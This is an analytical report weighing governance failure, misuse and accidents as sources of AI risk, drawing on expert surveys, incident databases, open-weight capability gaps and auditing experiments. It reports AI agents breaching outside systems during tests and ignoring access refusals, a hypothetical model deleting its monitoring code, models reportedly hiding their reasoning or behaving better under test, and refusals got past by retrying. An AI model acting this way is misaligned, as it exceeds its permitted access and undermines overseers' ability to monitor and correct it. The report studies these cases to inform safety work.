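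Removing all misuse would also leave 3.97 per cent, so governance and misuse would tie, and any figure above 1 per cent would make governance the larger risk. There is little evidence for a figure that high for catastrophes before 2030, because a takeover by a company's leaders would require several unlikely steps. A figure that high is more plausible for everyday harm, since a company can profit for years from a product it knows is hurting some of its users.

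## What expert estimates and incident records show

As far as anyone knows, AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can calculate the chance of one from past cases. Estimates for the years to 2030 can instead draw on expert judgment or on the smaller harms that have already happened.

Saeri and colleagues made the most direct attempt to compare AI risks with one another. They ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds. Experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. This helps clear up disagreements caused by misreading a question, and experts can disagree with a prominent colleague without having to do so in person.

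### How the Delphi study worked

The study had 272 participants from 37 countries. The researchers wrote to conference attendees and published authors, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached professional networks and accepted volunteers. They could track responses from 826 of the people they invited, of whom 163 took part. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of work on AI governance and risk. Most worked at universities or other research organisations. Only nine worked at a frontier AI company, so presumably few had seen first-hand how a developer decides what to release.

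The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, before the Hugging Face breach and the other incidents of 2026. A total of 214 people completed all three rounds.

Each participant rated only the risks he or she claimed to know about. The number of raters ran from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach their decisions. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, so an expert who gave 20 points to the top level was estimating a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. These are the levels for two of the ten kinds of harm:

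| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

The other kinds of harm include damage to infrastructure, privacy and democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, one of the research groups behind the study. A loss of $50 billion fits no level on the scale. This gap arose when the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because they found that some risks already cost more than that every year.

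Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments take no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

### The estimates

The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030.

| Risk | Raters | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
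| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | – | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Governance failure | 155 | about 14% | – | 5–10% |

Three of these figures are inferences from what Saeri and colleagues report. They put misalignment at 9 per cent after an 8-point fall, which implies about 17 per cent before. They give a range of 14 to 17 per cent for governance failure and competitive dynamics, so governance failure must be at 14 per cent. With mitigations, all 24 risks stay at 5 per cent or more and only five exceed 10 per cent. Governance failure is not one of the five, so it must be between 5 and 10 per cent.

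The order of the rows means little, because the top two risks are half a point apart and all the published intervals overlap. The intervals measure only how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, so the true figure could be well outside them if AI risk specialists as a whole are too worried or too relaxed. Competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks tie at 3.49 out of 5 on average severity across all five levels.

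### How the categories match the three views

"Weapons and cyberattacks" is the closest match to the misuse view, though it includes not only criminals and terrorists but also states that deploy autonomous weapons. "Misalignment" is part of the accident view. Comparing only these two rows would put misuse slightly ahead.

But the study divides accidents among several categories, including misalignment, failures of unreliable systems, and failures that arise when many AI systems interact. The Hugging Face breach would fit under misalignment or interactions. An expert who expects a catastrophic accident but does not know which kind has to divide that expectation among several categories, so each will look smaller than a single category for accidents would.

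"Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from what an AI system can do, whether a criminal directs it, it pursues its own aims, or it fails. Its place at the top of the table therefore doesn't show whether misuse or accidents are the larger risk.

No row measures developer governance failure, since the study's "governance failure" is about regulation and oversight. "Competitive dynamics" is closer because it covers developers that release unsafe systems to beat competitors, but it also covers races between states. "Power centralization" would include company leaders who use AI to seize power, but also much milder concentrations of wealth. No category is specific to developers that hide a failed test or carelessly leave an experiment running.

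For nearly all 24 risks, the experts rated the companies that build general-purpose models "highly" or "primarily" responsible for addressing the danger. They gave governments and regulators similar ratings. This is some support for the governance view's remedies, but the researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of duty, ability and causal influence. An expert could therefore hold developers responsible for addressing a danger they didn't cause, just as a water company has a duty to treat a river that somebody else polluted.

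Each expert also chose up to three risks that worried them most, which could be outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralization at 23.5 per cent and deliberate disinformation and surveillance at 22.1 per cent. This ranking is probably the study's best evidence for the misuse view, since two of the top three categories involve people using AI to do harm, although nearly three-quarters of the experts did not choose weapons and cyberattacks.

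### Double counting and slow catastrophes

Participants' comments show that they did not all count harms the same way. One gave governance failure a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe because it is "a direct cause of other harms", especially racing between developers and unsafe releases. Another raised the estimate for competitive dynamics after deciding that many disasters could be traced to companies cutting corners. A third cited Adam Raine's suicide as a harm from competition, reasoning that companies want chatbots to keep users talking. Another participant could reasonably have counted the same death under overreliance on AI.

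These experts included contributing causes, so some catastrophes appear in both the governance rows and the rows for misuse or accidents. Adding the rows would count those catastrophes more than once. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against combining the rows.

The total could be almost anything. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose each had exactly that chance:

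- If all 18 figures describe the same possible catastrophes, the chance of at least one is 10 per cent.
- If the 18 risks are independent, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent.

Nobody asked the experts for this overall probability.

Some of the catastrophes the experts had in mind may also be slow and undramatic. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the loss would reach $100 billion, even in a future that was good for society overall. A harm that costs $20 billion a year would reach the same total in five years, and another expert thought it would be hard to keep the cost of biased AI decisions below $20 billion a year. The estimates therefore may not be probabilities of a single disaster, the kind of event that most of the argument about engineered viruses and uncontrolled agents concerns.

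The estimates under pragmatic mitigations need similar care. The estimate for competitive dynamics falls by more than half, from 16.6 to 7 per cent, and the one for weapons and cyberattacks falls by about two-fifths. One participant thought developers could reduce competitive pressure quite easily, for example by jointly owning an insurance company and policing each other through it. But the researchers described the scenario only briefly, so others may have imagined strict laws or almost nothing. The researchers did not ask whether any particular measure would work.

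### Why forecasting tournaments give lower figures

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for precisely worded events, which the organisers can score later. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament that included subject experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-term predictions. It defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues report that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 from tournaments of this kind ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. Saeri and colleagues' own highest estimate is more than 60 times the top of that range.

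Much of the difference may come from the definitions. Suppose that a disaster ten times as deadly is a third as likely (an invented ratio):

- 800 million deaths is 800 times 1 million deaths, or about 2.9 steps of ten.
- The chance falls by a factor of 3^2.9, or about 24.
- 21.5% ÷ 24 = 0.9%.

That is still above the tournament range, but the Delphi study also counts a $100 billion loss with no deaths, which could account for the remaining difference.

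Estimates also depend on who is asked. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Experts know more about the technology, but people who already fear AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may be more worried than the wider field, particularly because each rated only risks in their own area.

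Superforecasters have not been reliable about AI either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, their median forecast for when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Underestimating what AI can do is different from underestimating the harm it will cause, but these errors are a reason not to assume that the lower figures are more accurate.

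Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", and cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is a loose standard, because estimates of 2.5 per cent and 20 per cent would meet it. The tournament figures quoted here also cover AI as a whole, so they suggest that the Delphi percentages may be too high but give no reason to move misuse above accidents or the reverse.

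### Polls of language models

Some researchers now ask language models to estimate risks. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) examines how well models can stand in for a panel of human experts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the probabilities from simulated experts were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average.

However, such agreement does not add an independent opinion. Language models learn from human writing, including published estimates of AI risk, so polling them in 2026 will mostly return views that human experts have already expressed. Ten models trained on similar text are also closer to one respondent than to ten. In the 2025 cybersecurity work, the simulated experts varied less than the humans, possibly for this reason. But their estimates were less consistent across scenarios, and did not always rise when the researchers described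 an AI system that could do harder tasks.

### How many incidents there are

Unlike expert estimates, incident records concern things that have happened. The AI Incident Database (2026) is a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Members of the public and specialists submit cases, mostly from news stories, and editors review them. Stanford University's *AI Index*, a yearly statistical report, gives 362 incidents for 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 in 2024. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that the number had already risen by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024.

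*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 108 entries added to the database from November 2025 to January 2026, and the editors added another 148 from May to July. Some of the events happened before they were added, including one of the 108 that dates from 2020. The May to July entries include a group of cases in which AI agents acted on outside accounts, money or infrastructure, sometimes during tests.

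The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a much larger collection, using software to find cases in the news. Its monitor listed about 14,800 incidents and hazards in May 2026 and about 17,600 in mid-September. It grew by nearly 700 entries a month, while the AI Incident Database added about 50.

The two collections differ in what they count. The OECD's includes hazards, meaning harm that has not happened but might. In July the OECD classed an open letter from economists about job losses as an AI hazard. In May it recorded Ukraine's use of AI-controlled turrets against drones as an AI incident because the turrets damaged enemy equipment. The turrets did what their operators wanted, and the entry has nothing to do with how an AI company is run. The monitor's total includes many events of this sort, so it is not a count of AI failures.

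### Intent, responsibility and severity

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts the AI Incident Database's cases by cause and type, with a language model doing the classification. Its summary gives these figures:

- People or systems caused 51 per cent of the incidents intentionally.
- Malicious actors account for 35 per cent of all incidents, and for 57 per cent of those from 2025.
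- AI system safety, failures and limitations account for 22 per cent.
- Of the 426 incidents with malicious actors, 329 are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

These figures support the misuse view more strongly on how often reported harm occurs than on catastrophe. The 97 malicious incidents outside fraud and manipulation make up about 8 per cent of the collection. They include disinformation and surveillance as well as weapons and cyberattacks, so the kind of misuse that experts rate most dangerous is a small part of the record.

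Intentional harm makes up a much larger share of reported AI incidents than it once did. In an older set of 100 cases, the AI Incident Database lists 72 as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share that came from unreliable systems fell. About half of all reported incidents now involve software that generates images, voices or video. These tools have made deception much easier, so part of the change is probably real. But reporters may also have stopped writing about ordinary AI mistakes once readers were used to them.

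The tracker classes 51 per cent of incidents as intentional but only 35 per cent as involving malicious actors, so at least 16 per cent are intentional harms that fall under another category. Some of these could be deliberate choices by companies, which would be relevant to the governance view, but the published percentages do not show how many.

Records of who was responsible are even less useful for judging developers. The AI Incident Database uses MIT's scheme, which classifies the responsible party as a human, an AI system or something else. Suppose a criminal clones a voice with a tool whose maker ignored repeated warnings about fraud. The entry would show that a human acted intentionally after the tool's release, and it would be the same if the maker had taken every reasonable precaution.

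The older set of 100 cases does name the organisations that had operational control. Google appears in 19, Amazon in 7, Tesla in 5, and Facebook and Apple in 4 each. Google has billions of users, so it could easily lead such a list without being the most careless company on it.

Severity is the hardest part to record. In the older set, 41 cases caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. The tracker rates severity in more detail, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) shows how much these ratings depend on who makes them. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports on 10 incidents and rated ten kinds of harm for each. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed at least that closely with the reviewers' final joint ratings,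 but the reviewers' own agreement was low.

Ten incidents is a tiny sample, and a larger study might find better agreement. But the result matters for the Delphi study too, because its severity scale comes from much the same sources. If two people disagree this much about harm that has already happened, small differences between forecasts of future harm deserve little weight.

### What the records leave out

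A case usually has to reach the press before it enters any of these collections. A fake video of a celebrity is easy to report because there are pictures and often a victim willing to speak, while a faulty agent inside a company may leave no evidence outside it. News-based databases could not have listed OpenAI's June breach of the Medicare portal that summer, because the company did not tell Australia about it until September.

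MIT's tracker may greatly undercount incidents that happen before a system's release. Only 2 per cent of its recorded incidents happened then. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, so 2 per cent would be about 30. OpenAI alone has admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing, though a database might reasonably combine many of them into one entry.

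This bias makes accidents at AI developers look rarer than they are. It hides governance failures even more, since many of them never lead to an incident. But misuse is under-reported too. Many fraud victims are too ashamed to come forward or never learn that the voice on the phone was artificial, and spies who use AI successfully will try to keep it secret.

The counts also don't account for how much AI was used. Reported incidents rose by 55 per cent between 2024 and 2025. If AI use doubled over that period, incidents per unit of use fell by 22 per cent. If use grew by only 20 per cent, that rate rose by 29 per cent. The OECD's monitor partly corrects for this by comparing incidents with all news about AI, and on that measure incidents have become less common. But the decline partly reflects how many other AI stories the press was publishing.

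Comparing the rates of misuse and accidents would require knowing how many people tried to do harm with AI and how many ordinary tasks people gave it. Developers could estimate both numbers for their own products from their records, but the public databases contain neither.

### From small harms to large ones

Most recorded AI misuse is fraud, which is almost no help in estimating the chance of a biological attack. Seismologists can estimate how often major earthquakes strike a region from its minor ones, because earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each step up the magnitude scale, but no similar pattern is known for AI incidents.

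Small accidents are probably more informative, because the same fault can do much more harm when an agent has more access. Airlines study near misses for a similar reason. How far this applies before 2030 depends on whether agents get access to critical systems.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about which estimates are right. The Delphi study's 21.5 per cent, spread evenly over five years, is about 4.7 per cent a year. A first year without a catastrophe was therefore about 95 per cent likely if those experts are right, and more than 99 per cent likely if the tournament forecasters are.

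## How much risk better governance would remove

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study expected cost-effective precautions to cut the chance of catastrophe from the leading risks by roughly half, though each expert had to imagine what those precautions would be. People who see governance failures as the larger risk think well-run, well-supervised developers would prevent much of the harm. Those who put misuse first expect that attackers would find other models, and those who put accidents first expect that systems would still misbehave in ways no manager knows how to stop.

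Better governance would change at least five things in practice:

| Measure | Use against misuse | Use against accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Only vetted users get the most dangerous abilities | Agents reach only the systems their task requires |
| Security of model weights | Thieves can't copy a model and strip out its safeguards | An agent can't easily copy a model to outside computers |
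| Time for tests | Testers find ways round the safeguards before attackers do | Testers find faults before customers or bystanders suffer |
| Authority to stop | Safety staff can hold back a model that would help attackers | Safety staff can end a test or training run after an alert |
| Incident disclosure | Other companies can look for the same attackers | Victims can make repairs, and other developers can check for the same fault |

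Weights are a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Most of these measures work only while the developer controls the model. An attacker whom OpenAI or Anthropic turns away can download an open-weight model instead, so how much the companies' restrictions reduce risk depends on how much less capable that model is.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models on an index combining many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They then averaged the gaps. The lag grew to six months when they counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one only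 if its score was strictly higher.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied here, the four-month gap would be nearly eight months.

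The UK institute AISI measured hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The leading open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI has fewer simulations than short tasks, so it considers the simulation the weaker evidence.

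Other tests broadly agree that open models are months behind, but not on how much the gap matters. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, a later model than the GLM-5.2 tested by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed US models. But the testing company Vals found a smaller difference on two simulated corporate networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81 per cent of the objectives, and an open DeepSeek model 73 per cent at a fraction of the cost.

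Meanwhile, closed models keep improving. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put a comparable open model between January and April 2027. This is an extrapolation, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the biggest recent jumps.

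### What a few months are worth

A delay helps most if defenders use it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a closed model capable of a new kind of attack appears at the start of 2027, its developer blocks all misuse, and an open model matches it six months later. Suppose also that the risk is the same in each month that attackers have such a model. Without the developer's restraint, attackers would have had one for 48 months by the end of 2030.

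- If defences do not improve, attackers still have 42 months. Restraint removes 6 / 48, or about 13 per cent, of the risk.
- If defenders use the delay to halve the risk in every later month, the remaining risk is equal to 21 of the original months. Restraint removes 27 / 48, or about 56 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that early access helps defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave 13 large US companies access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in software. A post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a paper that compared these companies with 267 Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic does not serve. The 13 disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws. The gain was only about 40 per cent when they were compared with 26 large companies outside China. Anthropic chose the participants, so some of the difference may be due to the companies rather than the model.

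Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Attackers can use a fix to locate the flaw, so a burst of discoveries by defenders can briefly help attackers too.

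So many critical software flaws were disclosed in October 2026 that some people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees it as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, and expects the rise in known flaws to take a long time to level off. A six-month head start is probably too short for hospitals and others that are slow to install patches.

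None of these hacking estimates gives the lag in biology, and AISI warns against applying its result to other capabilities. A lag of months would also help less in biology, because defence is slower there.

### Publishing weights is a governance decision

Open-weight models limit what closed developers can achieve, but a developer such as Z.ai or DeepSeek decides to publish each one. AISI emphasises that the decision is irreversible, because users can remove the safeguards and share copies, and the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals just by retrying a few times.

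How much risk better governance would remove depends on which developers improve. If only closed developers do, determined hackers are delayed by a few months. If every capable developer also withheld the weights of models with dangerous abilities, the protection could last much longer, at least until training such a model became cheap. That is hard to achieve because the leading open models in these tests come from Chinese companies, over which California and the US government have little power. Even in the US, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing models' cyber risks reportedly leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

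Publishing weights can be consistent with good governance. Users can keep their data on their own machines, researchers can study the model closely, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. A careful developer would weigh these benefits against tests of what the model could do without its safeguards. It might also publish a model trained without the dangerous knowledge. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, February 2026), a review led by Oxford researchers, describes early evidence that filtering the training data can achieve this in complex fields such as science, though it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxicity. The review describes removing knowledge after training as less promising, because attackers can often recover it.

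### Preventable accidents and unsolved problems

How much accident risk better governance would remove depends on how much harm comes from neglecting known precautions and how much from problems nobody has solved. Ziosi and colleagues similarly separate problems where companies have failed to apply accepted practice from those where scientists do not yet agree on an answer, and add a third group where frontier AI fits badly with established risk management.

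Most of the failures described so far involve both neglect and ignorance. The table divides them by judgement:

| Failure | Known precaution | Unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Stop the tests after the June alert; use the monitors OpenAI already had | Training agents that do not cheat when a task is too hard |
| Medicare breach | Cut off an agent when a site refuses it access | Getting agents to respect limits that nobody has spelled out |
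| Over-agreeable GPT-4o | Test for flattery before launch | Rewarding helpful answers without also rewarding pleasing ones |
| Distressed users in long conversations | Test whole conversations as well as single replies | Measuring harm that builds up over months |
| Internal models that reportedly hide their reasoning | Restrict what the models can reach | Monitoring a model whose written reasoning is false |

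Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company can often contain a fault it doesn't know how to fix. This favours the governance view for the accidents on record, most of which look preventable with better monitoring, narrower access or an earlier stop. Internal use is an obvious place to start improving governance, because Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who think developers may largely lack rules for deciding when their own staff can use a new model.

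Containment becomes less dependable as models get better at breaking into networks. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July breach, failed every attempt on the AISI network that the Astra models later took over. A sandbox that holds one model may therefore fail to hold its successor, although a developer could add a human response team, which AISI's network lacked.

The unsolved problems also get harder to work around. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that even experts struggle to spot a vulnerability in complicated code or an error in an advanced proof. A model can therefore get a high rating for work that is subtly wrong. Giving testers more time won't help much if they cannot recognise a failure.

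Governance could remove even this risk only if developers declined to train or run models they don't know how to control. Proponents of the governance view would consider that ordinary prudence. A proponent of the accident view could reply that it only postpones the danger until somebody solves the technical problem, and that rivals may not wait. Much of the disagreement about accidents is therefore about whether "good governance" includes a willingness to stop for as long as the research takes.

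### Experiments with outside checks

Researchers have run experiments on outside supervision in other fields, but no comparable experiment has tested it on AI developers. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, studied inspections by California's workplace safety agency, which chose some firms in dangerous industries at random. For the period from 1996 to 2006, they compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms in the same industries and regions. They counted injuries from insurance claims, because inspections often lead firms to keep fuller injury logs, which can make a safer workplace look more dangerous.

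Inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs. Levine told a congressional subcommittee that the improvement lasted at least five years. He and his colleagues found no sign that inspections cost jobs or put firms out of business, though their sales estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 8 per cent.

The study is slightly weaker than its title suggests. A review by the US Department of Labor classifies it as nonexperimental because the researchers did not know which firms the agency had considered and passed over, and had to build their own comparison group. The review rates the causal evidence as moderate.

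A second experiment concerns who hires the auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution, so the auditors had good reason to keep their clients happy. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine airborne particles). The true figure was 59 per cent, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues.

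In the full study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned half of 473 plants to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the real cost of the work.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the measurements, without warning.
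4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The same auditors were more honest under this system than at plants that still paid them directly, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants typically differ), mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most.

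More supervision doesn't always achieve much. In another Gujarat experiment, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate for some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. In their simulations based on the results, inspections the regulator targeted reduced pollution three times more than the same number of random ones. Yet the regulator still knew little about how much most plants polluted.

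### How far the experiments apply to AI

The lesson about who pays the auditor applies best to AI, because auditors want to keep their clients whatever the technology. The White House Accord lets developers choose their own auditors, and Ball's certifying bodies would compete for developers' business. The Gujarat results suggest that a public body should assign the evaluator, pay it from a common fund and have someone else repeat some of the tests.

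The effect sizes carry over to AI much less well. Inspectors can see an unguarded saw and engineers can measure chimney emissions, but no instrument measures how likely a model is to deceive its developer. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it, in which case even an honest auditor would report the wrong result. The experiments, like the airline and nuclear studies, also dealt with harms far more frequent than catastrophes. On the other hand, there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could inspect all of them closely rather than guess which ones to visit.

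The inspection result is still useful for checking optimistic estimates. In the earlier worked example, governance failure accounted for 42 per cent of the total risk, on the assumption that good governance would cut misuse risk by a quarter and accident risk by two-thirds. If it cut each by only 9.4 per cent, the share would be about 9 per cent. A full set of reforms might achieve far more than an inspection, but neither experiment found a drop in harm anywhere near two-thirds.

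### How little is known about AI risk management

Older industries can estimate how much a precaution reduces risk because they measure risk directly. Ziosi and colleagues cite the example of the US aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Frontier developers mostly set capability thresholds instead, such as whether a model can help make a weapon. A threshold can show that a model is more capable than the last one, but not how likely harm is with or without a safeguard.

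Some developers assess only how much risk a new model adds to what already exists. Their baselines vary and include their own previous model and their competitors' models, so the total risk can rise without anyone noticing. OpenAI's competitor clause has the same weakness.

A more ambitious method is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other industries have used safety cases for mature equipment, but Ziosi and colleagues question whether they suit technology that changes as quickly as AI. Safety cases could create false confidence, because an argument about known hazards cannot rule out a hazard nobody has thought of.

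The review proposes no solutions and does not claim to list every problem. It also leaves out security, so it doesn't assess how well developers could protect their models' weights. Still, it is strong evidence against precise claims about how much AI risk better governance would remove. Nobody has the data to show that the share is as high as 80 per cent or as low as 10 per cent.

### What better governance might cost

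Restrictions on attackers can also slow down defenders. Thirteen large companies got early access to Mythos Preview, while small firms and hospitals had to wait for others to find their flaws. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during OpenAI's breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because hospitals can't change tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can. Delangue's point is a stronger argument against a blanket ban on open models than for publishing a model whose abilities nobody has tested.

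Careful developers could also lose their lead by pausing. Closed models were about four months ahead of open ones on Epoch AI's general index. If all closed developers paused for six months while open developers carried on at the same pace, the best open model would end up about two months ahead, and nobody could withdraw it. This probably overstates the problem, since some open developers may train their models on closed models' answers and would therefore slow down too. But the risk of losing the lead is still a serious objection to a long pause that covers only some developers.

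Losing a lead is a poor objection to most of the other measures. A two-week pause like OpenAI's in August would use up about an eighth of a four-month lead. Switching on monitors a company already owns, or telling a victim promptly about a breach, would use up almost none of it.

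## What evidence would tell the views apart

Researchers could collect much of the missing evidence before 2030, but they would first have to agree on what would count against each view. People usually argue all three in ways that fit almost any event. After an AI agent breaks into a company, for example, one person blames the managers, another blames the model, and a third points out that a criminal could have done worse with the same model.

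### Predictions that could fail

The predictions in this table are interpretations, since few supporters of any view have named a result that would prove them wrong.

| What to observe | Governance view | Misuse view | Accident view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of serious incidents | Usually a precaution the developer skipped or a warning it ignored | Hostile users behind the worst ones | Often no known precaution that would have worked |
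| Developers with equally capable models | Far fewer incidents at well-run ones | Attackers move to the easiest model, so total attacks hardly change | Similar rates everywhere |
| Timing | More incidents after rushed launches | More attacks within months of a capable open-weight release | More incidents as agents gain ability and access |
| First years of outside audits | A lasting fall in serious incidents | Little change in attacks | A fall, then a rise as models improve |
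| Uplift trials with current models | Much less help from well-guarded models | Large uplift, even from open-weight models | No prediction |

Some dramatic events would do little to tell the views apart. Supporters of the governance and accident views both expect more break-ins by agents during tests, so a second Hugging Face breach would not favor either view. A large attack using an open-weight model would fit the misuse view, but also the governance view, because a developer chose to publish the model.

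It is more useful to compare developers whose equally capable models do similar work. If the best-run developers have as many incidents as the worst-run ones, that is strong evidence against the governance view, and if they have far fewer, that is strong evidence against the accident view.

### Root-cause investigations

After the Hugging Face breach, the evaluator METR proposed that companies log every such incident and let outsiders lead or review investigations of the most serious ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the investigators would run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

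It would help to compare incidents that a known, practical precaution would have stopped with incidents that nobody knew how to stop. Which kind an incident is can depend on why the model acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was merely confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough, but a model that meant to escape monitoring would get round the filter.

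Investigators would need a common coding scheme, a fixed set of questions that they apply the same way to every incident. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly overstepped its limits and one for how much it did to hide this. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, trace incidents to the system's design and training, the conditions it ran in, and its reasoning errors. Neither scheme is designed to establish whether a manager ignored a warning. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, want companies to preserve records of approvals, safeguards and the channels staff use to raise concerns, which would let investigators establish this.

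The scheme should also let coders record more than one cause for each incident. In its summary of the July breach, OpenAI (2026) mentions both that its models ran "under reduced safeguards" and that they took misaligned actions. A coder limited to one cause would have to leave out one of these.

Coding on this scale is feasible. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children and measured how well coders agreed on a random 150. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) had two researchers independently code 150 failures of working AI products, but it sorted the failures by the technical component where the fault began, so its results can't show bad management. Ideally, coders would judge each decision before learning how much damage followed, to limit hindsight bias.

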